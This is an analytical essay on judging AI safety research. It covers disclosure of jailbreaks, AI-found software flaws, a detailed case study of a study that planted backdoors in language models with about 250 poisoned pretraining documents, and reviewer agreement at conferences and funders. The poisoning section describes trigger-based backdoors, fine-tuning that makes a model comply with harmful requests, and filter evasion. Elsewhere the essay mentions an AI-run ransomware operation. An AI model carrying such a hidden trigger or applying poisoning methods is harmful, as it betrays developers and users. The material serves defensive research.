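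A developer that ignores private reports is like the vendor in the first row of the invented table, the only case there where full disclosure is clearly better than silence. But publishing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons could be disastrous, so a researcher can't safely use the traditional threat of publishing. Gleave and Barton-Cooper therefore want an independent body to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and set a deadline. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though it still relies on developers choosing to respond.

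### When AI systems find the attacks

Withholding a paper keeps an attack secret only until somebody else discovers it, and AI systems may be making that happen much sooner. Happe and colleagues collected the evidence about software. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and limited public access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

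Criminals have such tools too. In July 2026, investigators documented the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model, and someone used a freely available agent to break into Thailand's finance ministry. Most misuse is less sophisticated. Happe and colleagues read abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mainly use models to work faster and rarely to invent new attacks.

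In the calculation above, all this lowers $A$, the number of months until attackers find a flaw without help. As $A$ approaches zero, withholding a flaw no longer protects anyone, so publishing is better whenever it brings a fix sooner. But while developers restrict their best models, $A$ falls less for most attackers, who have to wait for open models to catch up. Withholding a software flaw that only the best models can find might therefore still give defenders about half a year.

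The case is weaker for attacks on AI models themselves. In 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, people broke defences that an automated search could not. This suggests that a clever jailbreak could, at the time, stay undiscovered for longer than a software bug. Models have improved a great deal since then. Researchers who believe anyone could find their attack can now test this before they publish, by giving a current model the same target, without the paper, and seeing whether it finds the attack.

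## How should a reviewer judge a result, and how reliable is the judgement?

Once researchers report a result, other people have to decide how much it matters. A conference accepts or rejects the paper, a funder decides whether to pay for more work like it, and a developer decides whether to change anything. They usually have to decide years before anyone can know the result's effects.

### Forms for stating the case

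Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet has 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own paper. Seven need a written answer and eight are boxes to tick. These are the main questions, shortened.

| Question | Why Hendrycks and Mazeika include it |
|---|---|
| How should this work reduce existential risk? | To get the overall case, ideally with objections and what would change the researchers' minds |
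| Which dangers or failures does it affect directly? | To identify the immediate causes of a disaster that the work would remove |
| Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Accidents also have indirect causes |
| In what future scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life? | Some work is beneficial but could never prevent a catastrophe |
| Does the result depend on strong assumptions, easy tests or delicate settings? | Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI |
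| Does the approach depend heavily on human reliability? | People are unreliable |
| Does it cost much in capability or profit? | Competition may stop developers from using it |
| How does it improve safety more than capability? | More capable systems can be safer or more dangerous |
| How might it speed up capabilities or bring dangers closer? | To make researchers look for drawbacks in their own work |

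Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sheets for five papers as examples, including the one that introduced Madry's adversarial training method for image classifiers. For that paper, they argue, much as FAR.AI does about reward models, that an advanced AI system would exploit every flaw in its measure of success, and that adversarial training might help developers build measures that are harder to exploit. They concede that resistance to tiny pixel changes may be irrelevant to building such measures. They also ticked the box about trade-offs, because the method makes classifiers less accurate and training more expensive.

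A critic can see from this sheet which assumption to challenge, namely that a method for images will also work for measures of success. But the sheet doesn't include any result that would count against the argument, even though the guidance for the first question suggests including one. The form also lacks questions about whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack, who would use the result, and whether another team would soon have produced it.

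Researchers may not be the best people to fill in such a form. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked researchers how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was about 70%, but the conference accepted about 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. A completed form is therefore more useful as a list of claims to check than as an assessment.

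Conference impact statements are mostly about harm. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist on which researchers stated whether they had discussed their work's potential negative effects on society, and reviewers had to say whether the discussion was adequate. Neither the checklist nor the review form had a specific question about claimed benefits, so a researcher could complete the checklist without defending a claim that the work reduces catastrophic risk.

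Reviewers also disagreed about which papers raised ethical problems. That year, two committees independently reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have put about 0.6 papers on both lists, so the reviewers agreed more than chance would predict, but not enough to rely on a single committee.

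Researchers can also write out their theory of change and give each step a probability. For a new defence against jailbreaks, the researchers might give an 80% chance that it survives an independent attack, then a 50% chance that a named developer tests it, a 40% chance that the developer adopts it, and a 50% chance that attackers have no equally good alternative. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole chain has a probability of

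$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.08$$

These figures are invented, and estimates in a real review would also be guesses. Writing them down still helps, because a reviewer can dispute one step without rejecting the rest, and can check some steps later.

### Benefits too indirect to trace

Hendrycks and Mazeika object to demanding a direct link between research and a failure. Their objection also applies to such chains, because a single sequence of steps leaves out feedback loops and causes that act together.

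Suppose a company under pressure to release products cuts its safety team. The smaller team notices fewer problems, so its reports look reassuring, and managers cut the team again. If a model later causes a disaster, no single decision or component is the root cause. Research that reduced the work needed for safety checks might have kept the team effective, but the researchers could not have said in advance which disaster it would prevent.

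Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of diffuse causes includes safety culture, the cost of safeguards, how many people and how much computing power a safety team has, whether a field rewards safety work, and how well an organisation's leaders understand its risks. Timing also matters, and they cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that people make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. They also argue that decision-makers in a crisis use whatever ideas are already available, so a method that nobody wants today may be valuable later.

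This is a good argument against rejecting a paper just because its benefit is indirect. It doesn't help a funder choose between two papers that both claim indirect benefits. Evidence $E$ changes the odds that a project helps according to

$$\frac{P(\text{helps} \mid E)}{P(\text{doesn't} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{helps})}{P(\text{doesn't})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{helps})}{P(E \mid \text{doesn't})}$$

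If every possible observation is equally likely whether or not the project helps, the last fraction is always 1 and no observation can change the odds. A funder would then have to decide based on prior opinion alone.

Researchers can often restate an indirect benefit in a form that evidence could refute. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Claim that nothing could refute | Claim that evidence could refute |
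|---|---|
| The work improves safety culture | Within two years, three developers that don't run this test now will run it before every release |
| The work makes safeguards cheaper | The new filter will add less than 1% to running costs and block fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests |
| The work prepares the field for a crisis | Engineers who have never used the method will be able to add it to a current model within a week |

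Some effects of a single project will be too small to detect. A funder can instead look at a group of projects and check after five years whether companies changed their practices and whether they cite the research as a reason. If even a large programme would leave no evidence of its effects, a funder has no good reason to prefer it to another.

### The 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) is a good test of the five questions because it got a striking result with harmless behaviour. The study was by researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, and attackers can add to that text. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data,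 such as 0.1%, which made larger models seem harder to poison because they train on more data. The 2025 study instead used a fixed number of poisoned documents.

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. To the data they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

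The team detected the gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, but it didn't work with 100 documents.

For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

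Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the team continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the other, they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

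**Is it true?** The evidence that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor is strong. The team repeated each training run, saw the effect in several kinds of model and used a measure that doesn't require anyone to judge harm. The claim that the number stays nearly constant is a little weaker, because the main experiment tried only three numbers. The minimum could have been just over 100 for the 600-million-parameter model and as high as 250 for the largest, which had almost 22 times as much data. If the minimum grows in proportion to a power $k$ of the amount of data, then

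$$k \le \frac{\ln(250/100)}{\ln(260/12)} \approx 0.30$$

At the highest growth rate this allows, a model trained on 100 times as much data as the largest one tested would need about 1,000 documents, which is four times as many but still very few. The bound assumes that the pattern continues well beyond the sizes the team tested.

**Does the result hold for the systems and attackers that matter?** Almost anyone can put text on the web, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. But the poisoned documents also have to get through the developer's filters, and the backdoor has to survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test either step in a realistic setting, and they call earlier evidence on survival inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived later training,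 but it used models of at most 7 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors survived better in larger models, but those backdoors had not been planted during pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' own experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The fine-tuning attack avoids some of these obstacles, but the attacker then needs access to a much more closely held dataset, for instance by working for a contractor that supplies it.

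**Does the weakness lie on a path to catastrophe?** This is the weakest part of the case for counting the study as work on catastrophic risk. The backdoor it tested makes a model write gibberish, which is a nuisance. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. A backdoor that removes refusals is more worrying, but an attacker can often get the same help from a jailbreak or an open model without refusals. The most serious case would be an agent that works reliably for months and then sabotages a power grid or another AI system when the trigger appears. The researchers don't know whether a few hundred documents could teach such complicated behaviour.

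**Will anyone act on it?** AI developers can screen training data, test finished models for hidden triggers and check who supplies their fine-tuning data. The study gives them a way to set a target for screening. If a filter removes a share $c$ of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must supply

$$\frac{250}{1-c}$$

If a filter is equally likely to catch each document, one that removes 99% would raise the number the attacker needs from 250 to 25,000, and one that removes 99.9% would raise it to 250,000. If the attacker finds a disguise that always gets past the filter, 250 are still enough. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, so at least one developer knows about the result, but it may not have changed how it collects data.

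**Would the benefit have come anyway, or does the result help attackers more?** Few university groups could afford to train so many models from scratch, so the result might have taken noticeably longer without this team. A developer could have run the same experiments privately, but would have had less reason to tell its competitors. The study could also encourage attackers, as the team acknowledges in its ethics statement. The team argues that similar attacks were already public, that it released no code or data, and that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Acting second helps the defender, who must still find 250 documents among hundreds of millions. On balance, publication looks justified, because defenders who believed that size protected them had little reason to search.

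The study therefore shows that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. This removes one reason to worry less about larger models, but it doesn't establish that someone could use the method to cause a catastrophe. The following results would change that assessment.

| Follow-up result | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|
| The backdoor survives a leading developer's full training process | Much more relevant to deployed systems |
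| A few hundred documents make an agent carry out sabotage when it sees a trigger | A direct path to catastrophe |
| Complicated behaviour needs hundreds of thousands of documents | Relevant mainly to nuisance attacks |
| Ordinary data filters remove nearly all poisoned documents, even when attackers adapt | Little remaining danger from this route |
| A developer adopts better screening because of the study and independent testers can't get past it | Evidence that the study reduced risk |

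Another reviewer could accept all these facts and still score the study higher or lower, depending mainly on how likely they think the sabotage scenario is.

### How often do conference reviewers agree?

NeurIPS has twice measured this kind of disagreement by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the second in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large.

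| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different with another committee. The 2021 disagreement rate of 23.0% is slightly too low, because the total includes 118 papers that researchers withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses records from the ICLR conference and reproduces the 2021 rate in a simulation with three reviewers per paper, so the problem probably isn't limited to NeurIPS.

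Many of these papers were borderline. When the 2021 organisers asked senior reviewers about papers on which the two committees disagreed, the reviewers answered 48% of the time that the paper could have gone either way, 45% of the time that their own committee was right, and 7% of the time that the other committee was right. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

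The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. The same is probably true of a funder who can support only the top few per cent of applicants.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They split the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

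$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality of paper $i$ that all reviewers see, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s personal opinion of paper $i$. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

Averaging several reviewers should reduce the effect of personal opinion. In this model, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers should have a correlation of

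$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27/3} \approx 0.75$$

The actual correlation between the committees was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence call the 2014 figure consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers. So adding reviewers seems to help less than the model predicts.

They also checked whether the scores predicted a paper's citations over the next seven years. The 414 accepted papers showed no significant correlation (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they found published elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and bad at identifying strong ones. Some of the difference between the two groups may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves less variation to compare.

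### Can experts or AI models pick the better proposal?

Conference reviewers judge finished papers mostly on scientific merit. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a task closer to a funder's, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

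Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Discussing the proposals in pairs didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose, to 68%, only for judgements that a researcher said they were strongly confident in after the discussion. Each researcher's judgements were compared only with those of researchers from other pairs, so the increase didn't come from partners persuading each other.

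Baig and colleagues also studied recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work, both of which can be fixed. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI or a technique would behave, and 21% from weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently. More careful reading can't settle these disagreements, but scoring each quality separately would make them visible.

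For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals that were relatively clear choices, in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with that researcher 77% of the time. Anthropic's blog post on the study gives 83%, using a more common method that works for only 50 of the pairs.

The best of the 19 AI models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. The others weren't distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach about 60% between a third and a half of the time, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computation, which suggests some real skill. But the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the test provides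 less information than 92 independent comparisons would.

Changing the order of two proposals shifted an AI judge's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The AI judges also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A funder using an AI judge should at least present each pair in both orders.

A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. With more time, reviewers on a real grant panel might agree more often, although the NeurIPS reviewers had weeks and still disagreed a lot.

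AI models do much better when a task has a measurable answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and interpreted the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human experts with less than half as much computation for its experiments. Together, the two studies suggest that reviewers should use AI models to rerun a paper's experiments or attack its defence, but be much more cautious about asking them whether the problem matters.

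### Choosing among close proposals

Agreement rates can be turned into a rough estimate of how often a panel is right. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and every judge picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The table works backwards from $a$ to $q$, and then gives the chance that a majority of the panel picks the better proposal.

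| Agreement between two judges | One judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (all pairs, before discussion) | 62% | 68% | 78% |
| 68% (strong confidence, after discussion) | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 77% (the final 92 pairs) | 87% | 95% | 99.7% |

The top row better describes a panel choosing among close proposals, because the final 92 pairs left out the close ones. Even nine judges would choose the worse proposal more than a fifth of the time. The figures are also optimistic because real judges' errors are not independent: they have similar training, follow the same fashions and have friends in common. With an agreement rate of 53%, it is quite possible that the judges have no skill.

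Two proposals can look equally good but have very different effects, so choosing the wrong one can matter. Suppose one would do ten units of good and the other would do one. A judge who picks the better proposal 62% of the time would achieve 6.6 units on average, compared with 5.5 for a coin toss and 10 for a perfect choice. Better information could therefore be very valuable, and a short pilot study of both proposals may provide more of it than another meeting.

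The evidence supports using panels to remove clearly weak proposals. Among the rest, a funder should not treat a half-point difference in score as meaningful. It could pay for pilots, spread the money more widely, draw lots, or let individual reviewers back a proposal that others dislike. Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove all subjectivity, because consistent errors are more likely than varied ones to shut out the same kind of work every time.

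Even perfect agreement between reviewers would not show that the work they choose reduces risk. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references, which would always agree but make bad decisions. The thirteen defences that Tramèr's team broke had all passed peer review. In the *TASTE* study, the correct answer is the proposal a confident expert preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which helped more.

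A funder could test its reviewers by asking them for predictions along with their scores. For each proposal, reviewers would estimate the chance that the result survives an independent adaptive attack, and the chance that a named developer changes a safeguard because of it within two years. The funder would also have to follow up on some rejected proposals to learn whether its reviewers had been wrong to reject them.
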